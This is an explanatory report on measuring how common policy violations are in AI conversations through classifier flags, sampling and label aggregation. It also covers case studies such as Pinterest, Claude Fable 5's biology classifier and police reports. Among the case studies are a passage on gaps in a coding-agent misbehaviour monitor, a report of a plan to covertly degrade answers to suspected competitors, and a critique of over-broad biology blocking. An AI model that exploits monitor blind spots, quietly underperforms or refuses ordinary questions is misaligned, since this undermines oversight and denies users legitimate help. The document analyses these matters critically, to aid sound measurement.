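Random sampling is inefficient in the running example because 999 out of 1,000 labels go to innocent conversations. A provider can do better by dividing the conversations into groups, or strata, by classifier score and having people label a larger share of the high-scoring ones. To estimate the total number of violations, it multiplies the share of labeled conversations in each group that are violations by the size of that group, then adds the results. Labeling more of the high-scoring conversations doesn't bias the estimate, because each group is weighted by its true size.

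Suppose the provider uses two groups, flagged and unflagged, and can afford 10,000 labels. Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels within it. Here that means about 2,300 of the 10,890 flagged conversations and 7,700 of the 989,110 unflagged ones. If people find 190 violations in the first sample and one in the second, the estimate is

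(190 / 2,300) × 10,890 + (1 / 7,700) × 989,110 = 900 + 128 = 1,028 violations, or 0.10%

The table compares the approximate margins of error for the methods so far, using 10,000 labels in each case.

| Method | 95% margin around the true rate of 0.10% |
|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | ±0.22 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | ±0.20 points |
| Human labels only, random sample | ±0.06 points |
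| PPI++, random sample | ±0.06 points |
| Human labels in two strata | ±0.025 points |

The provider would need about 63,000 labels to match the last row with a simple random sample. When a harm is rare, which conversations the provider labels therefore matters more than the formula.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations. The sample of 7,700 contains fewer than one violation on average, and each one that people find represents 128 in the full data. Finding none would lower the estimate to 900, and finding two would raise it to 1,157. The provider still needs to sample this group to learn how many violations the classifier misses.

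*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes the same point about research that uses a language model's labels. Reading a sample of flagged items quickly shows how many were flagged wrongly, but a random sample of unflagged items consists mostly of correct labels. Yet in the paper's example, missed cases caused all of the bias in the final result. In an uncorrected count of a rare harm, false flags usually cause most of the bias.

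The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how many labels a claim requires. If people check n conversations and find no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because a classifier with error rate f gets all n right with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × f is about 3. To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a provider therefore needs about 30,000 innocent conversations with no false flags, or about 47,000 in total if one is falsely flagged. In the two-group example, if people found no violations in a sample of the 7,700 unflagged conversations, there could still be up to 385 missed ones.

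A small sample can also become unreliable when a few labels get very large weights. *Lumen-bench* (2026) studies harmful actions by tool-using models in several languages. It used a language model to sort 16,822 responses into four categories, and one person relabelled 83 Portuguese responses, between 13 and 25 from each category. Weighted by category size, these labels implied that 82.5% of the responses were harmful, compared with the model's 94.8%. The interval was wide, from 69.4% to 92.9%, because a single disagreement in a large category could change the result noticeably.

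A provider can also use importance sampling, which gives each conversation its own chance of selection instead of using a few groups. The chance rises with the conversation's score, and the provider divides the label's weight by it. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine importance sampling with grouping. They keep each group's share of the labels equal to its share of the data, because Neyman allocation requires standard deviations that are unknown before labelling. Within each group, they favour the items that the classifier is most likely to have got wrong.

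They tested this on six datasets by estimating how often a classifier was wrong. For a classifier of handwritten digits with an error rate of 1%, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On a breast cancer dataset, where the scores were a poor guide to errors, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but the combination was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On another set of digits, however, the combination was only 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while importance sampling alone was 3.4 times as efficient.

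The best items to label also depend on the question. Yue, who found that language models' labels falsely showed toxicity rising in deeper replies, designed a sampling method called Threadsafe to correct such trends. It chooses comments that are hard to predict or have a large effect on the trend, and uses human labels to correct the model's. In simulated audits, its 95% intervals were reliable with 250 or more labels. In the worst case, the intervals from PPI++ with random samples contained the true value in only 55% of audits, because some trends depend heavily on a few comments that a small random sample rarely includes. With a thousand human labels, Threadsafe ruled out the false rise.

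### Pinterest's daily measurements

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has used for this kind of sampling every day for over a year. The system estimates what share of a day's views went to content that violates a particular policy, so an image with a million views counts a million times as much as an image with one view.

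Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement classifiers. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking items some chance. A language model then labels the sampled items according to written instructions that policy experts have reviewed. To undo the uneven sampling, the system divides by each item's chance of selection:

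prevalence = sum of (views × label / chance of selection) / sum of (views / chance of selection)

The risk score affects which items the model labels but is never used as a label. If the score gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. In a simulation with a badly degraded score, the interval was 63% wider and the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate. In real use, samples drawn by score had 6 to 11 times the share of violations found in samples drawn by views alone, depending on the policy.

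Relying too heavily on the score to choose the sample makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few low-scoring items were very unlikely to be selected, so they got very large weights when they were.

The labels come from a language model, so the sampling doesn't remove the model's own errors. Pinterest checks for these before launching a measurement by comparing the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers and with labels from policy experts. After launch, people label a random part of the daily sample, and the company retests the model on updated expert labels. The daily check uses the same sampling design as the main measurement, so it estimates the model's error rates across views. A convenient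 set of old examples could give different rates if widely seen content is harder to label.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards and monitors these error rates separately, although it could use them in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the figure every day. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change that the measurement should detect. For three policies, this change was 5% to 6.5% of the usual rate, based on 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. Dobi and colleagues prefer this approach because estimating a very low false-positive rate requires many items that don't violate the policy. With too few, a daily correction would add more error from noise than it removed by correcting bias.

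This is sensible for a daily chart, but deciding not to correct requires much the same evidence as correcting. If the measured prevalence is 0.1%, showing that the false-positive rate is below a tenth of that (0.01%) requires the model to label 30,000 harmless items without an error. A team that checked 500 a day would need two months, during which the model or the content might change. The usual 95% intervals also account only for sampling error, so they are too narrow if the model's labels are biased. Outsiders can't tell how much this matters because Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential.

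Pinterest at first treats any jump in the measured rate as suspect, because false flags push up the rate of a rare violation. The system labels the same items again and sends those that most affect the result to experts. If the model caused the jump, the team corrects the figures for the affected days.

An AI provider could copy most of this design, using conversations in place of images. The human checks would be harder because chatbot conversations are private, whereas Pinterest's reviewers can look at content that other people have already seen. A provider that lets nobody read conversations would have to compare classifiers with one another instead.

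### When the classifier reports zero

Correcting the flag rate does not help if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A prompted classifier scored each test conversation, an automatic gate passed or failed it, and a person also read the transcripts. In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that the reviewer found. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none of them, although the reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects.

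When the apparent prevalence is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity minus 1, which is zero if the specificity is perfect and negative otherwise. The corrected rate can therefore never be above zero, whatever the sensitivity. A flag rate of zero would result if the agent had no defects or if the gate couldn't detect any.

If the gate had flagged 10% of conversations, the formula would have given a usable answer. With a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%, the corrected rate would have been between 29% and 56%. Zhang, Wang and Lei present this only as an illustration. Nobody had measured the specificity, and their sensitivity is the share of recurring problems that the gate caught, not the share of faulty conversations. Their test program also produced many of the situations that the gate handled worst, so the gate might do better with real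 customers.

The gate returned zero because it ignored the classifier's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The classifier had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The scoring system had no category for such problems, so the classifier recorded 113 of them under "brand voice". The researchers could have counted the notes and then corrected the count with human labels.

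A count of zero flags can be informative if the classifier's sensitivity is known. Suppose earlier tests had shown that the gate catches 20% of faulty conversations. If it then flagged none of 100 conversations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% on its flag rate, and therefore 15% on the share of faulty conversations. But this gate did not respond to conversation quality, so no number of passes would have been evidence that the conversations were sound. Prediction-powered inference would still work, because when a classifier always answers zero, the estimate is the average of the human labels.

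That average depends on who does the labelling. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people independently check the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight conversations marked as defective by both. The estimated defect rate would be 19% with the first person's labels and 11% with the second's. Every method in this section treats the human labels as correct, so none can remove that difference. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three reviewers matched the experts' labels better than a single reviewer did, which suggests that a provider should spend part of its budget on having several people label the same conversations.

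OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 system card that a monitor rating the severity of coding agents' behaviour from 0 to 4 never gave a 4. There is good evidence that this monitor can recognise serious cases. OpenAI ran it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, and it gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of the runs. But when OpenAI removed the description of a type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, fewer than half of the level-3 cases of that type still scored a 3, although 95% scored at least a 2. The absence of a 4 is therefore weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that the instructions don't describe.

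## Combining classifiers when no labels can be trusted

A provider may have no labels it can trust, because privacy rules stop anyone from reading the conversations or because careful readers disagree about them. If it can run several classifiers on the same conversations, it can still combine their flags, and under some conditions it can estimate how often each classifier is wrong.

### Any flag, all flags or a majority

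Suppose the provider in the running example adds a third classifier, C, that has the same error rates as A and B and makes errors independently of them. The table shows the results under different voting rules.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One classifier alone | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8% |
| At least one flags | 99.9% | 2.97% | 30,670 | 3% |
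| At least two flag | 97.2% | 0.03% | 1,270 | 77% |
| All three flag | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 730 | 99.9% |

If one flag is enough to count as a violation, the provider misses a violation only when all three classifiers miss it, but it also counts every classifier's false flags. The violation rate measured this way is usually far too high. Zeng and colleagues cut the any-flag rate for the word list and the moderation model from 3.00% to 0.90% when they corrected it for precision. Requiring all three flags removes nearly all false flags but misses more than a quarter of the violations. A majority vote produces fewer false flags and misses fewer violations than a single classifier, but only because the classifiers' errors are independent.

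Voting also counts a poor classifier's vote as much as a good one's. To weight the votes, the provider needs to know each classifier's error rates, which it apparently can't measure without true labels.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different answers. Their algorithm has four steps:

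1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate the prevalence and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each item is a true case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

In this invented example, a screener has picked out 5,000 conversations, among which violations are common, and classifiers X, Y and Z have labelled all of them. The last two columns show the estimated probability of a violation.

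| Flagged by | Conversations | Majority vote | After one update | At the end |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| X, Y and Z | 658 | Violation | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| X and Y | 82 | Violation | 95% | 88% |
| X and Z | 352 | Violation | 75% | 46% |
| Y and Z | 162 | Violation | 72% | 44% |
| X only | 208 | No violation | 16% | 9% |
| Y only | 98 | No violation | 13% | 8% |
| Z only | 1,728 | No violation | 3% | 1% |
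| None | 1,712 | No violation | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The majority vote labels 1,254 conversations (25.1%) as violations. If that were right, Z would flag 93.5% of violations but also 46.1% of everything else, whereas X and Y would flag only 5.6% and 2.6% of everything else. A flag from Z is therefore weak evidence. For the 352 conversations that X and Z flag but Y doesn't, step 3 multiplies the prevalence by the probability of each classifier's answer:

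if a violation: 0.251 × 0.871 × (1 − 0.719) × 0.935 = 0.057

if not: 0.749 × 0.056 × (1 − 0.026) × 0.461 = 0.019

The probability of a violation is 0.057 / (0.057 + 0.019), or 75%. Adding up the probabilities for all 5,000 conversations gives 1,208 violations, and later updates bring the total down to 1,000. By then the algorithm estimates that X has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, Y has 80% and 95%, and Z has 90% and 50%. These estimates match the rates used to construct the example, even though the algorithm had no true labels.

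It can do this because there are as many independent counts as unknowns. Three classifiers produce eight patterns of flags, and since the eight counts must add up to 5,000, only seven can vary independently. The seven unknowns are the three sensitivities, the three specificities and the prevalence.

The model would fit the counts equally well with "violation" and "no violation" swapped throughout, so the provider has to assume that the classifiers are right more often than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that the model can't tell which answers are true if too many labellers deliberately give wrong ones. The model also puts every item in a definite class. *AGORA* (2026), which compares ways to combine language models' ratings, notes that this is the wrong model when the quality being rated is continuous. Emotional dependence on a chatbot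 is probably continuous.

### Two classifiers and two populations

With only two classifiers, the provider has three free quantities (how often both flag, only A flags and only B flags) and five unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that a second population with a different prevalence makes up the shortfall. The two populations together supply six quantities, and there are now six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. Each quantity gives an equation. For instance, in each population

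share flagged by both = prevalence × sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate of A × false-positive rate of B

Hui and Walter applied this to two tuberculosis tests, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from a Missouri sanatorium.

| | School district | Sanatorium |
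|---|---:|---:|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |
| Estimated prevalence | 2.7% | 71.7% |

From these counts they estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of infections and Tine missed 3.1%. The sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, of whom Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine missed 3.3%. The estimates are close to these rates, but this comparison checks only how often the tests missed cases.

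Researchers now use the method widely on animal diseases. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its three assumptions: the disease's prevalence differs between the two populations, each test has the same error rates in both, and the two tests' errors are independent given an animal's true disease status.

An AI provider could easily find two populations with different prevalences, such as conversations about programming and conversations about relationships. But their content also differs, so the same classifier may make more mistakes in one than in the other. Suppose the true rates of violations are 0.1% for programming and 1% for relationships, and A and B each catch 90% of violations in both. Each has a false-positive rate of 1% for programming but 1.5% for relationships, where innocent conversations are harder to judge. Solving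 the six equations then gives prevalences of 0.26% and 2.6% and a sensitivity of only 56%. The method counts the extra false flags as violations and, because A and B seldom make those flags on the same conversation, underestimates the sensitivity of both classifiers. The data would not reveal the mistake, since the wrong answer fits all six quantities exactly.

### Do language models make independent mistakes?

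Hui and Walter thought it was reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, "e.g. X-ray versus blood test". Their own example used the Mantoux and Tine tests, which hardly met that standard because both are skin tests. People's errors aren't independent either. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones.

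The evidence is worse for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

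Some of that agreement may simply mean that certain wrong answers are tempting. The measure also doesn't carry over to flagging, because two classifiers that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same answer. What matters there is how often they are wrong about the same items. Two studies from 2026 measured this as the correlation between models' errors, and converted it into an effective number of independent labellers:

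effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the reference label. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two chatbot replies.

| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
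|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nine models (Kohli) | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Which reply is better? | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Which reply is better? | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three models (Hossain and colleagues) | The same question, on a safety dataset | 0.60 | 1.4 |

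The three frontier models were right 91–93% of the time on the general set of replies, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent models would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When Kohli's models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent models.

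Disagreement among people about the items explains little of Kohli's result. People dispute many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Changing the prompt did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Neither study used misuse classifiers on live traffic, where the correlations could be higher or lower. A higher effective number also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, a group of models prone to the same bias were wrong together on more and more items. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions got worse.

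### How shared errors mislead a panel

A small overlap in errors can ruin an estimate for a rare harm. Suppose that A, B and C have the same error rates as before, but 0.2% of innocent conversations are a kind of crime fiction that all three flag, and the rest of their errors are still independent. All three now flag about 2,730 conversations, of which 729 are violations, so the precision of a unanimous flag falls from 99.9% to 27%.

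The Dawid–Skene model doesn't solve this problem, because it fits whatever hidden category best explains why the classifiers agree, and here that category is violations and crime fiction combined. Given these flags, it estimates a prevalence of 0.30%, three times the true rate. It also estimates that each classifier has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 99.2%, both too high, and that a conversation flagged by all three has a 99.98% probability of being a violation.

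With three classifiers and seven unknowns, the model fits the counts perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that its assumptions hold. A fourth classifier would provide enough extra data to check them, but the usual checks are weak. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) reports simulations of about half a million datasets with four tests, two of which had correlated results among people with the disease. Standard methods identified the correlated pair in only 10–12% of cases and wrongly flagged an independent pair in 50–65%. They detected a problem with the model as a whole in 65–74% of cases.

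In those simulations, assuming independence made the correlated tests look more sensitive and the disease rarer than they really were, because the model counted people whom both tests missed as healthy. Shared misses therefore lower the estimated prevalence, and shared false flags raise it. A provider that doesn't know which kind of error its classifiers share can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

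### Three replies

One response is to combine classifiers that work in different ways. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, allows for correlated errors between two antibody tests because both measure the same biological process, but treats their errors as independent of those from a genetic test and a culture. An AI provider might similarly combine a word list, a language model and a record of the account's activity.

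Choosing models from different companies does not ensure that they are independent. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of independent models to 1.9. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones, and adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. A more independent panel was not always more accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three frontier models from different companies, but the mixed panel did better on the safety dataset (71.3% against 68.0%).

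Very different classifiers may also detect different things, as the word list and the moderation model did. Their errors might then be nearly independent, but the hidden category the algorithm finds might not match the provider's policy.

Another approach is to model the dependence between labellers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this by adding a number for each pair of labellers that describes how strongly they tend to vote together. In an example from the paper, the first and third of three labellers usually agree, and the second usually differs from both. On one item, the second and third vote yes and the first votes no. Even with the correct rates for each labeller, multiplying them as if the votes were independent gives a 97% probability that the answer is yes. The true probability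 is 4%, because this combination of votes is 25 times as likely when the answer is no.

The example is contrived, but the method also worked on real data. When six language models labelled comments as toxic or not, the method was right 79% of the time, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumed independence and 69% for a simple majority. About half of the comments were toxic, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method handles rare harms. The method also needs many labellers. Six provide 63 free quantities for estimating the 43 unknowns in the fullest version, but three provide only seven, and even the basic Dawid–Skene model needs all seven.

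Kohli is more pessimistic about weighting the models' votes. The Dawid–Skene model and accuracy-based weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, and on one dataset Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple majority (70.7% against 72.0%). Kohli didn't test Balasubramanian and colleagues' method, so the results don't conflict, but no weighting method can correct an item that every model gets wrong in the same way.

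The most honest response is to publish a range of prevalence estimates. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that estimates from these methods always depend partly on the model chosen, so the provider can recalculate the estimate while varying the assumption it is least sure of. In the crime-fiction example, it might assume that all three classifiers flag anywhere from zero to 2,500 innocent conversations. The estimated prevalence falls from 0.30% to 0.06% as that number rises, a range that includes the true rate of 0.10%. Every value in the range fits the flags equally well, so collecting more conversations would not narrow it, but learning what the classifiers have in common might.

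The same approach works for missed cases. Okkaoglu and colleagues give the limit on how strongly two tests' results can be correlated, which depends only on the tests' sensitivities. If A and B each catch 90% of violations, at least one of them catches 99% when their misses are independent and 90% when they miss the same ones.

### Using disagreement to choose what to read

If people are allowed to read a few conversations, they can use the classifiers' disagreements to choose which ones. When the models in Berlin and Swanda's study disagree, software traces the disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafts a change for a person to approve. Berlin and Swanda insist on using models from different companies because models from one family share biases. Kohli's results suggest that this precaution helps less than they expect.

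A simple way to rank conversations is by how evenly the votes split. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a measure called vote entropy, which is highest for an even split and zero for a unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong. In Kohli's data, the majority was wrong on about 37% of the disputed items and 9% of the unanimous ones. Reading every disputed item would have uncovered about 250 of the 280 errors, but 681 of the 1,000 items were disputed because the material was so ambiguous.

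The method is better suited to rare harms, as long as the classifiers' errors are independent. A majority vote of classifiers A, B and C would flag 1,270 conversations, 298 of them wrongly. In 540 of these conversations the vote would be two to one, and a reviewer who read only those 540 would find 297 of the 298 false flags.

With the crime fiction added, the reviewer would read about 430 split votes and find about 190 false flags. About 2,000 more false flags would stay in the count because all three classifiers agreed on them. Reading just 50 of the unanimous flags would reveal the problem, since about 37 would be false. A kind of violation that all three classifiers miss is much harder to find. If there were 50 such violations, a reviewer sampling unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 19,000, on average, to find each one.

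## How disagreement affects blocking, review and regulation

Disagreement between two classifiers changes what happens to a conversation only when the provider's threshold falls between their scores. If one classifier gives a 5% chance of a violation and the other gives 40%, a provider that blocks replies only above 50% lets the conversation continue either way. A provider that sends everything above 2% to a reviewer reviews it either way.

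### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a classifier with calibrated scores gives a conversation a probability p of being a violation. If the provider acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake with probability p. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a missed case)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false positive. It is 50% if the two are equally bad and 2% if a missed case is 49 times as bad.

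In this invented example, a classifier has scored a million conversations, of which 1,000 are violations.

| Calibrated score | Conversations | Violations among them |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 200 | 190 |
| 60% | 400 | 240 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 200 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| About 0.007% | 984,400 | 70 |

An unnecessary review wastes a few minutes, a mistaken block frustrates a user, and a mistaken ban may cost someone their work. The provider might therefore choose these thresholds:

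| Action | Cost of a false positive : cost of a missed case | Threshold | Flags | Violations among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Send to a reviewer | 1 : 49 | 2% | 5,600 | 830 |
| Block the reply | 1 : 1 | 50% | 600 | 430 |
| Close the account without review | 9 : 1 | 90% | 200 | 190 |

All three thresholds are sensible, but none gives a good estimate of prevalence. The flag rates are 0.56%, 0.06% and 0.02%, while the true rate is 0.10%. If the provider lowered its blocking threshold from 50% to 15%, blocks would rise from 600 to 1,600, which would look like a surge in misuse.

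A provider can publish a rate without deciding about any single conversation, so it doesn't need a threshold. It can average the calibrated scores, which here implies the correct total of 1,000. With finer scores, some threshold would also produce exactly 1,000 flags, but only until the traffic changed.

OpenAI matches the penalty to the strength of the evidence in its new ChatGPT warnings, which Newsroom America describes. When someone appears to be looking for child abuse material, ChatGPT interrupts, OpenAI removes the conversation, and the user loses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. A mistake does more harm at each step, so OpenAI should be more certain before taking that step.

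Repeated flags make a violation more likely only if the classifiers' errors are unrelated from one flag to the next. In the running example, a conversation flagged by one classifier has an 8% chance of being a violation, and one flagged by two independent classifiers has an 89% chance. If a novelist's crime scenes set off a classifier once, they will probably set it off again, so a fifth flag adds little evidence to the first.

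### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. When the classifier fired, the system passed the question to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. A reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?", according to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

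Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company chose such a wide margin. The company found in testing that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial requests can also look alike. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. The alternative to a broad classifier was to delay the model's release for weeks or months, including for people who had no interest in biology.

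The threshold rule supports much of this. A false positive does fairly little harm because the user still gets an answer, while a missed case could be catastrophic. If Anthropic thought a missed case was 100,000 times as bad as a false positive, it should block any request with more than about a 0.001% chance of being dangerous. At that threshold, nearly all the borderline requests it blocked would be harmless. Another reason for a margin is that skilled attackers disguise their requests, so a score calibrated for ordinary users may be far too low for them.

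But the argument doesn't justify blocking "What is protein?" Blocking that question prevents no harm, because the answer is in school textbooks and wouldn't help even someone planning an attack. A margin that covers such questions makes sense only while the provider has no classifier that can tell them apart from dangerous ones. A fallback hardly matters to someone asking about a blood test, but a biologist loses the abilities that made Fable 5 worth using. Anthropic expected legitimate biology users to find the restrictions frustrating. Understanding AI judged that the model's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

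The angriest critics at launch objected to a different restriction, Anthropic's plan to give worse answers, without disclosure, to people who seemed to be developing competing language models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Anthropic quickly replaced it with a visible switch to another model. Visibility matters for measuring errors as well as for trust. The reporter could complain about the protein question because the fallback was visible. If the system had quietly given a worse answer, no one outside Anthropic could have identified it as a false positive.

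In August, Anthropic released a new version of the classifier after rewriting its rules with detailed exclusions for harmless uses, consulting internal and outside experts, and retraining it on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers still can't use it for much of their work.

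Some of the 85% comes from the new rules and some from a classifier that applies them better. Anthropic changed both together and doesn't say how much each contributed. Many of the earlier fallbacks count as classifier errors only under the new policy, since the policy at launch was to block nearly everything in biology.

Anthropic's reference to testing suggests that it ran the same questions through both versions, in which case user behaviour could not have affected the figure. In live traffic it could, because people who had given up asking Fable 5 about biology might return once it answered them. Suppose users asked 100,000 biology questions a day before the update and 80,000 led to fallbacks. An 85% reduction would leave 12,000 fallbacks. If the number of questions then doubled, there would be 24,000 fallbacks, and the provider's logs would show a fall of only 70%.

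The 85% figure gives a rough upper limit on the old classifier's precision. If the new version caught every request in the test that the new rules cover, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now allows, so the old classifier's precision under the new rules was at most 15%. The figure doesn't show whether the new version misses dangerous requests more often than the old one. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate.

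A fallback-based measure of dangerous interest in biology would have fallen sharply in August, even if users had kept asking the same questions.

Anthropic also has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to other Claude models with looser biology safeguards. This fits the threshold rule too, because a request to modify a virus is less likely to be dangerous if it comes from a verified vaccine researcher. The probability of danger can therefore fall below the threshold without any change in how Anthropic weighs the two kinds of mistake.

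### Precision after a classifier leaves the laboratory

The threshold rule requires a probability that is accurate for the provider's own traffic, and a classifier's developer can't supply one. OpenAI's (2026) model card for its image classifier for child abuse material has a section on precision in live use, which varies with how common abuse is on a platform.

Prevalence affects calibrated scores too. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a test set in which half the images are abusive, and an image scores 90%. The odds that it is abusive are 9 to 1. On a platform with a different prevalence, and provided that abusive and innocent images each get the same mix of scores as in the test,

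odds on the platform = odds on the test set × (odds of abuse on the platform / odds of abuse in the test set)

If one upload in 100 is abusive, the odds become 9 × 1/99, and the probability is about 8%. If one in 10,000 is abusive, the probability is about 0.09%. At that lower rate, an image would need a score of 99.99% on the original scale to have a 50% chance of being abusive. An organisation that copied a 50% threshold from the test set would fill its review queue with images that are not abusive.

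Each organisation therefore has to measure precision for itself. OpenAI has made this possible by approving only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, the American centre that collects such reports. An organisation can use its reviewers' decisions to calculate what share of flags are correct, but not how many abusive images the classifier misses, because the reviewers see only flagged images.

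SafetyKit, another early user of the classifier, found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That figure is the classifier's sensitivity for one kind of material, so it isn't comparable with the share of flags that reviewers confirmed at fal.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that organisations need published performance data to decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers. A model card can help by giving sensitivity and false-positive rates at several thresholds, which an organisation can combine with its own estimate of prevalence. A single precision figure is much less useful because it depends on the prevalence in the test set.

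### Reports to the police

In September and October 2026, journalists reported two cases in which Anthropic had told the police about a conversation with Claude. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the first, based on a story in the *San Francisco Standard*, which obtained the police report. On a Friday in August, a user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. Police had not arrested him when the story was published on September 4.

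The second case, which WINK News in Florida reported first, led to an arrest. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) cites the arrest report, which alleges that a woman told Claude on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, and a review team read them and told the police. Deputies arrested her at home. The sheriff said she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary". Court records list a felony charge under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*).

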